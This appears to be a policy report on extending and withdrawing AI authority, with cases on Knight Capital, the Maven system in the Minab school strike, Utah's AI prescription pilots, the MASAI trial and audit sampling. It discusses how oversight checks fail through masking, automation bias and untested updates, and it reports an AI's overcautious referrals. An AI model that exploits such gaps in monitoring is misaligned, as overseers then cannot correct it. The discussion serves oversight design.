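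An off-switch is most useful when staff are allowed to use it before they understand the fault. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its attempt at repair made things worse. While the router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started Power Peg too. If staff had disconnected the router first, they could have looked for the cause without adding to the loss.

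Knight knew how to build automatic stops, since one of its trading groups had them for some strategies. It had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Limits that block an order in advance

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls against such errors. The controls must be reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject duplicate orders and orders whose price or size looks wrong, whether judged individually or together over a short period. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) also requires that surveillance staff get immediate reports of trades, that the broker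 review its controls at least once a year, and that its chief executive certify them. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule does not specify how high the threshold should be. SEC staff later said that choosing it requires "reasonable business judgment", according to Mondaq. This is sensible, since a limit that suits a small broker would block normal trading at a large one, but a firm could set its threshold so high that no order ever reaches it. Compliance reviews can be just as ineffective. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm satisfied it, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

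A claims office could borrow several of these controls. The simplest is to compare the system's output with its input, which the SEC found Knight did not do. For example, 2,000 claims should never produce more than 2,000 payments. The office could also cap total daily payments and reject any payment that would exceed the cap. Brokers must keep their financial limits under their own direct and exclusive control, so that a customer can't loosen them. The office should likewise prevent its supplier from raising the tool's limits, because the supplier wants the tool to be used more.

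Wrong refusals are harder to limit in this way. A broker's losses show up in its accounts within seconds, but a wrongly refused claim looks like a saving. If a broker disconnects a router, its customers can often trade through someone else, but claimants can't get their benefit from another office if theirs stops processing claims. So when an automatic stop trips, the claims office should go back to the previous version of the tool and keep paying existing awards.

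### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

Armies have strong reasons to act faster than an enemy, but a wrong strike cannot be undone. The main American example of a military AI decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Maven includes Anthropic's AI model Claude, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

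The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, is reported in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* as saying that AI helped staff get through vast amounts of data while people kept the final decision on what to attack. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. An opinion piece, *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), counts 13,500 American strikes in Iran and says that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target or only that it displayed the map.

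An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, calculates that a thousand strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This figure is 24 hours divided by 1,000, not a measured review time, and it matches the claims office's 86 seconds by coincidence. Several teams can work on different targets at once, and staff may have examined some targets long before the war. But checking a thousand targets in a day, at an hour each, would have required more than 40 teams working around the clock.

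There is little public evidence on Maven's accuracy. Military Times cites Defense Department data that put its accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, but recognising a vehicle in an image is only part of choosing a target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early military use of AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that the AI reduced harm, and civilian harm rose after its introduction, though the rise could have had causes other than the software.

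### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although a preliminary military review in March judged that its forces were probably responsible.

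The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017, and that a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but the analyst's software had no link to the military's target-development database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

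Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that several failures combined, according to NDTV. They said the demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, the data were out of date, and the military had cut the staff who protect civilians and relied too heavily on AI. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

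AI's part in the strike is still unclear. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign say human analysts made the mistake, and that the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades. Both accounts could be true if Maven drew its recommendation from that list. Nobody has shown that AI decided on the strike by itself. It is also unknown whether anyone carried out target vetting (an optional check of the intelligence behind a target) or asked for software to compare old and new images of the site.

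The wrong database entry went undetected for years. It harmed nobody until the campaign, which acted on more than 1,000 targets in a day. A slower campaign would have given staff more time to find the error, but they had already missed it in peacetime. A limit on the age of the evidence would have been a more direct safeguard. Armesto and Kolb's travel agent is not allowed to rebook a flight using airline data more than 15 minutes old, whereas the images used for Minab were seven years old. A similar rule could stop a system from proposing any fixed target until someone has compared it with a recent image. The number of strikes would then depend on how many comparisons staff could make.

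The military has since moved in this direction. Central Command tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Whether these checks would catch another error like the one at Minab depends on the sources available to them, because rechecking the old database would have turned up the same wrong entry.

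### The Chinese ship

CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed on 18 September that a false report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the material as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Officials examined the report closely only shortly before the planned boarding, when armed personnel were preparing to go aboard.

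The story relies on four anonymous sources, and the military did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. It is also unclear why officials took a second look, and therefore whether a routine check worked or the military was lucky.

The problem here was speed, and a cap on volume would not have helped because a single report caused the danger. The chatbot produced a conclusion and then a polished document, and readers treated it as they would any other intelligence report. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials familiar with the government's systems, there is no single standard for checking AI-produced information. One remedy would be a mandatory hold on any operation that could start a fight with another state until a second analyst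 has traced the central claim to its original source. If the report were marked as AI-assisted, that analyst would know where to start.

### The argument over faster targeting

The Pentagon wants more speed. Its 2023 AI strategy aims for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), and its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, according to Military Times. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI, partly because officials fear that China will pull ahead. Some of the work that AI speeds up doesn't involve choosing targets. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI some military leaders urge caution* (2026) describes special-operations troops using AI to rewrite top-secret intelligence at a lower classification within seconds, so that drone operators could see it.

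Defence against drones is the best argument for speed. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can find and destroy an incoming drone without a person approving each shot. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval could cost more lives than letting the interceptor fire under rules set beforehand. The article is much more cautious about using AI to attack. Another Ukrainian system, Avengers, identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 70 an hour around the clock, which people then validate. At that rate, the article warns, exhausted staff may simply approve what the system proposes. It recommends supervised autonomy for fast defensive fire and human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions.

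This division fits the test of reversibility if delay counts as a harm. Delay in firing an interceptor lets a drone through, and firing one by mistake usually destroys a machine, though it could also hit a friendly aircraft. A strike on a building that has been there for years can usually wait for another photograph.

The War on the Rocks article accepts that armies will not give up the speed, but argues that they can't keep their present form of oversight at that speed. It proposes using AI to strengthen the checking, for example with a second system that constantly challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It also calls for allied governments to agree now on which judgements stay with people, including whether a lawful strike is wise. For example, a commander may be a legitimate target but also a participant in secret ceasefire talks, and the article argues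 that no algorithm can settle how much the talks are worth.

The proposal is promising but untested. A second system could check every target and raise objections that a tired officer would miss. But like any machine reviewer, it needs testing with planted errors, such as a school listed as a barracks, because it will share the first system's mistakes if it reads the same database.

Human rights advocates and some researchers doubt that final human approval means much at this pace. At a congressional hearing on 16 September, reported by Military Times, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. She wanted systems tested under realistic time pressure, including for whether operators can interrupt them. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked how far the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of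 strikes. He also cautioned against blaming AI for everything, since people decide how much civilian harm is acceptable and AI can also help check intelligence.

Feldstein's question matters because exposure depends on how long errors take to detect, and the Pentagon now has less capacity to detect civilian harm. In May, a review by its inspector general found that the programme for reducing such harm had lost staff, its data platform was no longer funded, and its senior committee had stopped meeting. Without those people and records, the Pentagon may not find out how often its targeting goes wrong.

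*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for a mandatory pause after grave civilian harm, followed by an independent audit and a public account. The pause would stop targeting automatically, and its trigger would be set before anyone had a reason to dispute it. Pausing every strike could give an enemy time to recover or attack, which is a serious objection during a war. A narrower pause would reduce that risk. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. Commanders could then have suspended strikes on fixed targets with old imagery until someone had rechecked each one, and continued with the rest.

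## Extending authority in stages, on test results

A cap of 400 claims a day makes sense while an office knows little about its tool. If the tool proves accurate, the same cap leaves staff doing work by hand that the tool could do at least as well. The office can loosen its limits gradually by using authority stages, which are defined levels of delegated authority, each with a test for moving up and a trigger for moving down. An office that can still stop easily at an early stage will lose little to a bad tool, but only if its test can distinguish bad tools from good ones.

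A pilot in Utah shows that such tests are harder to design than they look. An AI system there began renewing prescriptions in the winter of 2025–26, and at first a doctor checked every renewal. The state has published its contract with the company, some early results and much of the argument over them.

### Utah's contract with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month contract with the state's licensing division and Doctronic, a health-technology company. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms and is the signed version despite its title.

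A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks for newer records in Surescripts, an electronic network that holds prescription records. If it finds a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and either approves the renewal or refers her to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal back to one.

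The AI may only renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The contract lists the roughly 190 drugs the AI may handle. Doctors' review becomes lighter over three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
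| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ from the contract on two points. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes 250 reviews for each class of drug, but the contract's figure is 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule, and each group of drugs now advances separately once it has reached 250 prescriptions and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has approved the move, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the contract requires them to review every case until phase three.

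Counting by drug group is a clear improvement over a single count for the whole list. Under a single count, if 230 of the first 250 patients had renewed statins and allergy pills, doctors would have checked at most 20 renewals of riskier drugs before the whole list advanced. The groups may still be too broad. The contract's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two stronger blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. If the state uses those classes, 250 aspirin renewals could qualify all three drugs for the next stage.

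The contract also sets no pass mark for the things Doctronic must measure in phase one, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. The office must approve each new phase, so it can refuse if the results look poor. But officials who choose the standard after seeing the results may choose one that the results already meet.

### The first five months

The state published results in May, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, before approving the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. For every 100 requests, the results are roughly as follows.

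| What the AI did | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72 | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Referred the case | 28 | 19 | 9 (thought it overcautious) |

Doctors therefore disagreed with the AI in about 15 cases out of 100. The nine overcautious referrals took up doctors' time and perhaps delayed patients. The six renewals matter more, because in phase three most renewals of that kind would go to the pharmacy without anyone seeing them.

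A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and in 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the second doctor saw only the questioned cases, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If both doctors had had to approve, the rate could not have been above 91%. The state rightly points out that doctors disagree with each other, but to measure how much, it would also need second opinions on a sample of the renewals that the first doctor approved.

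Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and gives no count. If it contained 100 recommended renewals, a 91% agreement rate would be compatible with a true rate between about 84% and 96%. The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

Before the pilot, Doctronic had cited a much higher figure from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That study covered urgent care rather than prescription renewals, and it measured whether the plans matched rather than whether there was enough information to renew. A tool can do very well on one task and worse on the next, so an organisation should test it on the task it is about to delegate.

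Other early evidence was mildly encouraging. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that about three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for the later phases.

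### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately, with 11 of its 14 members signing. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal calls for a clinical reassessment, and that a patient who keeps renewing without one could stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

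The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The doctor's prior review was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's main worry, because phase one is meant to decide whether the state can do without that review.

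Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, was more sympathetic in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She thought the pilot deserved careful analysis because many patients, especially in rural areas, struggle to see a doctor. But according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she found little information on how well the system performs and no plan to evaluate it independently after launch. She also criticised Doctronic's terms of service for disclaiming liability, and warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an approved tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

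The state has acted on some of this. Besides starting the independent review, it proposed in May that Doctronic delete a clause claiming that the company can't be held liable for malpractice. It also proposed exempting renewals under the pilot from a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater. The office now meets regularly with a working group from the medical board. It has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, used for headaches, and flecainide, used for irregular heartbeats.

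The American College of Physicians (2026) nevertheless urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah.

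Doctronic's contract ran until October 2026, and the state's FAQ says that continuing it would take a new decision and would not be automatic. In the same month, Utah announced three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will treat mild to moderate acne, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems. The last two go further than renewing prescriptions, because the AI assesses the patient and proposes a new treatment.

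The state has also signed agreements for future tests with two large health systems, one of which expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators will take part in the expanded programme. This meets one of Mello's criticisms for the newer pilots.

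### How much 250 cases can prove

Another Utah pilot does have pass marks. Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric drugs, including common antidepressants but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, for patients already taking them. It must refer patients who are pregnant or show signs of suicidal thoughts or mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and then on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

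More than 98% of 250 means at least 246 agreements, so the AI passes with four disagreements and fails with five. Four in 250 is 1.6%, but the AI may have been lucky. If its true rate of disagreement were 3.6%, it would still have a 5% chance of four or fewer. A pass with four disagreements therefore leaves room for a true rate of about 3.6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If *d* is the true rate, the chance of passing is

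Σ C(250, *k*)·*d*^*k*·(1 − *d*)^(250 − *k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 4

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of 250. The second test works the same way, with at most nine disagreements in 1,000.

| True rate of disagreement | Passes the 250-case test | Passes the 1,000-case test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 1.5% | 68% | 7% | 5% |
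| 3% | 13% | almost never | almost never |

A system with a 3% rate of disagreement has about one chance in eight of passing the first test, but almost no chance of also passing the second. But in the second test, patients receive the drugs before doctors review the renewals. At a 3% rate, about 30 of the 1,000 renewals would be questionable. The state could reduce that number by ending the phase at the tenth disagreement, when the AI can no longer pass. At the same rate, this would happen after about 330 requests on average.

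The two tests together would also fail a good system, one with a true error rate of 1%, more often than not. A larger sample makes it less likely that a bad system passes or a good one fails. In the invented claims office, the tool gets four of 1,600 renewals wrong, a rate of 0.25%. Suppose the office wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5% before it lets the tool pay renewals without prior review. With a sample of 2,000, it could allow at most four errors, and the tool would pass only 44% of the time. With 5,000, it could allow 16 errors, and the tool would pass 87% of the time. Checking 5,000 renewals at a little over seven minutes each would take one officer 100 working days.

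Allowing retakes makes a test easier to pass. A system with a 3% rate of disagreement has a 13% chance of passing Legion's first test, but if the supplier could retake it with fresh patients, the chance of passing within five attempts would be about 50%. An office should require the supplier to find and fix a cause of the failure before trying again, and should set a stricter pass mark for later attempts.

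Samples this size are unlikely to reveal rare harms. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 renewals has a 2.5% chance of appearing in the first 250 and about a 12% chance of appearing in all 1,250. The state would need about 30,000 renewals without a case to be 95% confident that the harm occurs no more than once in 10,000.

Testers can partly avoid this problem by simulating dangerous cases. Suppose one patient in 1,000 takes a combination of drugs that makes a renewal dangerous. If the AI correctly stops all 300 of 300 simulated renewals for such patients, its true miss rate is probably below 1%, which puts the risk to a random patient below one in 100,000. Showing the same thing with ordinary patients would take about 300,000 renewals. This method works only if somebody has thought of the danger and the simulated patients describe themselves as vaguely as real ones do.

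Utah's newer rules for acne treatment distinguish serious errors from minor ones. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with doctors in at least 95% of several hundred cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that bars it from prescribing. Requiring only 95% agreement is reasonable if most disagreements are about which cream to use. But catching every hard stop is weak evidence of safety if few patients had one. If 30 of 300 patients should have triggered a hard stop and the AI caught them all, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%.

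### Why agreement with doctors is not the same as safety

Utah's doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so a fact it had never collected could not lead them to disagree with it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full medical record may contain but a pharmacy record leaves out, including recent lab results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses, and hospital notes showing that another doctor has stopped the drug. For example, a patient may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since she was prescribed an antidepressant, and that can make the drug risky. If she doesn't mention the diagnosis, both the AI and the reviewing doctor may approve the renewal, and the state will count their shared mistake as a success.

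Alan Smith, the medical board's chair, pointed out that patients leave things out by accident as well as on purpose, according to minutes published by the State of Utah. The AI also can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who is renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, though a pharmacist can (Drug Topics, 2026). The doctor who first prescribed the drug might notice that something was wrong, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to the patient to tell her, although it does send the renewal to Surescripts, where connected medical record systems can retrieve it.

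Automation bias may also inflate the agreement rate, which the state could check by planting some wrong recommendations.

The strongest reply is that ordinary renewals are often no more careful. The memorandum describes doctors approving refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states, including Utah, giving emergency refills based only on dispensing records. Running out of medicine also harms patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 people a year die in the United States from not taking their drugs as prescribed, though Doctronic's co-founder attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription.

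These are good reasons not to compare the AI with an ideal doctor. But the memorandum concedes that they are not a complete defence, because up-to-date records matter most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It rejects a rule requiring either a patient's full record or a free appointment with a clinician, since 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular primary-care provider. Instead, it recommends that Doctronic offer both and record why patients decline. For blood thinners, it also recommends questions about bleeding before every renewal, recent lab results on file, and a visit to a doctor after about 90 days.

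To find out whether patients do better or worse with the AI than with the usual route, the state could compare hospital visits, side effects and days without medicine in two similar groups of patients.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The Swedish MASAI trial made that kind of comparison for breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms.

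The AI decided how much human attention each mammogram received, but it could not clear a woman by itself. Even this narrow authority reduced the number of readings by 44%, from about 109,700 to 61,200. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

A higher detection rate does not prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which appear between a clear mammogram and the next screening. These include cancers that radiologists missed, and they tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. Counting them takes about two years of follow-up, and measuring how often the AI agreed with radiologists could not have replaced that count.

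The final paper, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the top of the interval fell just below that limit. The AI-supported procedure was therefore not much worse, and it saved a great deal of work. The result doesn't establish that AI prevented interval cancers, because the difference could easily be due to chance.

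MASAI is much stronger evidence than an agreement rate. Randomisation made the two groups alike, the researchers set the standard in advance, and the trial measured an outcome that matters to patients. But it ran in one Swedish screening programme, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A hospital with different equipment or less experienced staff would need some evidence of its own.

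Few organisations could run a trial of this size, and even with more than 100,000 women it recorded only about 175 interval cancers. A claims office could still run a smaller trial, randomly assigning half of its renewals to the tool and half to staff for a month, then comparing overpayments, successful appeals and missed rent. This would reveal common harms quickly. For rare ones, the office would still depend on simulated cases and on keeping decisions reversible.

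### When an update voids the evidence

A test result applies to the version of the tool that was tested. Legion's AI could pass both stages in the spring and run on a different underlying model by the autumn, and the results from the 1,250 reviewed requests would then apply to a system no longer in use. Doctronic's contract promises regular updates to its clinical guidelines and the use of patient outcomes in training, but does not require retesting after an update.

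Even a small adjustment can matter. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found so many of the referrals overcautious. If the company eliminated all the overcautious referrals, the AI would approve about 81 requests in 100 instead of 72, and roughly one approval in nine would be of a kind it used to send to a doctor. The AI might also approve some requests that it had been right to refer. The state's office has said it isn't rushing to reduce the overcaution, which is sensible while it has so little evidence about these borderline cases.

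Requiring a full new trial after every change would be too strict, because suppliers would put off fixing known faults. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, the tests each change must pass, how the company will introduce the changes, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes, including a new intended use, generally need a fresh review.

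An office could write a similar plan into its contract with a supplier. For the invented claims office, it might look like this.

| Change | What the office requires |
|---|---|
| New layout for letters | A quick check that the wording is the same |
| New threshold for paying a claim | A review of the claims whose outcome changes |
| New version of the underlying model | A replay of past claims, then a trial on 400 claims a day |
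| New kind of claim, or permission to refuse | A return to the first stage |

A replay takes much less work than the original test because the office already knows the right answers to the 5,000 renewals it checked. It can run them through the new version and compare the answers. Suppose the two versions differ on 40 renewals, and the new version is right on 30 of those and wrong on ten. It has made fewer errors overall, but staff should find out what the ten have in common. If they are all claims from people who have recently moved house, the new version may have a fault that will affect everyone in that position.

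Testing on old claims can also give a misleadingly good result if the supplier has trained the new version on them, so the office should keep some of its test claims secret. The replay can't show how the tool handles claims unlike those in the sample, so the new version should start with a limited share of real work. None of this is possible if the supplier can change the model without telling anyone, as some online services do. The contract should fix the version and require notice before any change.

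### Trust that grows without a test

People also extend authority informally, as they get used to a tool. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using records from its programming agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each of the agent's actions or let it act without asking. New users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

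The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, much as Utah's second phase moves from prior review to later review.

This may be a reasonable way to supervise programming. Software often comes with automatic tests, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of her code. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service looked irreversible. But the study can't show that the users' trust was justified, because it did not measure how many errors they missed. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent before reaching 750 sessions, which would make those who remained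 look more trusting.

A user who has completed 750 sessions has seen more cases than Legion's first test requires. If none ended in disaster, and she would have noticed one, she can be fairly confident that disasters occur in fewer than about 0.4% of sessions. That may be good enough for a hobby project but not for a payment system that runs thousands of sessions a day. Her confidence also rests on sessions that span different tasks and versions, and nothing requires her to start again when the model changes.

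The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety research, advises graduated autonomy, in which developers and users give a system more freedom to act as evidence of its reliability builds up. An office can put this into practice through formal stages, deciding beforehand what evidence it needs, for which decisions and for which version of the system. Formal stages are slower than relying on a user's own judgement, and requiring 5,000 checked claims for every minor permission will frustrate staff.

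Reviewers' informal trust in a tool can help an office decide what to test first. If experienced reviewers in the claims office have started approving one type of renewal within a few seconds, they may have learned that the tool is reliable there, or they may have stopped looking. The office can find out by planting errors among those renewals and independently checking a sample. If the tool's error rate is low enough, the office can formally authorize it to pay those renewals. If reviewers are approving the tool's mistakes, they have already given it more authority than its accuracy justifies.

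## Monitoring, undoing decisions and withdrawing authority

A tool can pass every test and get worse afterwards. Its supplier may change the model, parliament may change the benefit rules, or different kinds of people may start to claim. An office that has extended a tool's authority therefore needs a way to notice when the tool no longer merits that authority, and a plan for what to do then.

### An audit sample with an alarm

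Suppose the invented claims office picks 100 of the tool's 2,000 decisions at random each day. An officer decides each one again without seeing the tool's answer, and the office counts the tool's errors. It raises an alarm if it finds 11 or more errors in five working days, or 500 checked decisions. In that sample, it would find five errors on average at the normal error rate of 1%, and 15 if a fault raised the rate to 3%.

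The actual count depends partly on luck. If *m* is the expected number of errors, the chance of an alarm is approximately

1 − Σ exp(−*m*)·*m*^*k* / *k*!, summed over *k* = 0 to 10

This is the Poisson formula, which is standard for counts of rare events. The chance of a false alarm in a five-day period is about 1.4% when *m* = 5, and the chance of detecting the fault within one period is 88% when *m* = 15.

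Checking 100 decisions a day, at a little over seven minutes each, occupies two officers. The office can detect faults sooner or more reliably only by adding audit staff or accepting more false alarms. The table assumes a working year of 250 days.

| Checked per day | Period | Alarm at | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting a 3% rate in one period | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
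| 100 | 5 days | 11 errors | 0.7 | 88% | 2 |
| 100 | 5 days | 9 errors | 3.4 | 96% | 2 |
| 100 | 2 days | 6 errors | 2.1 | 55% | 2 |
| 40 | 5 days | 6 errors | 0.8 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 250 | 2 days | 11 errors | 1.7 | 88% | 5 |

Under the last arrangement, the office finds the fault three days sooner than under the first and prevents 120 wrong decisions, but it needs three more officers all year. If a fault like this happens once a year, the office uses more than six officer-days for each wrong decision it prevents. It would do better to check 250 decisions a day only for the first few days after an update, when a new fault is most likely.

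A small fault can do more damage than a large one because it takes longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 1.5%, the chance of an alarm in any five-day period is about 14%. The fault then lasts 36 working days on average before an alarm and causes about 360 extra wrong decisions. A rise to 3% lasts less than six days on average and causes about 230. The office could add a second, slower alarm at 50 errors in 40 working days. This would detect a 1.5% rate about nine times in ten and give a false alarm roughly once every two years.

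Staff should also look at what the errors have in common. If four of the week's six errors involve people who have just moved house, the office should investigate even though the total is well below 11. It should count refusals separately, because they are a small part of a random sample and do the most harm.

If real faults begin about once a year, or in 2% of five-day periods, only a little over half of the alarms will be genuine. The first response therefore has to be acceptable even when the alarm is false. The office could move the tool down one authority stage the same day, for example by restoring prior review, and then check several hundred more decisions. If these show no fault, the tool gets its authority back. If they do, it has to pass the test for the stage it lost again.

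### Measuring the tool before anyone corrects it

The audit has to look at the tool's own recommendations, because final decisions include the reviewers' corrections. Results can stay good while the tool gets worse, a problem that Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls masking. If the tool is right in a share *s* of cases and reviewers fix a share *c* of its errors, the share that is right after review is

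*s* + (1 − *s*)·*c*

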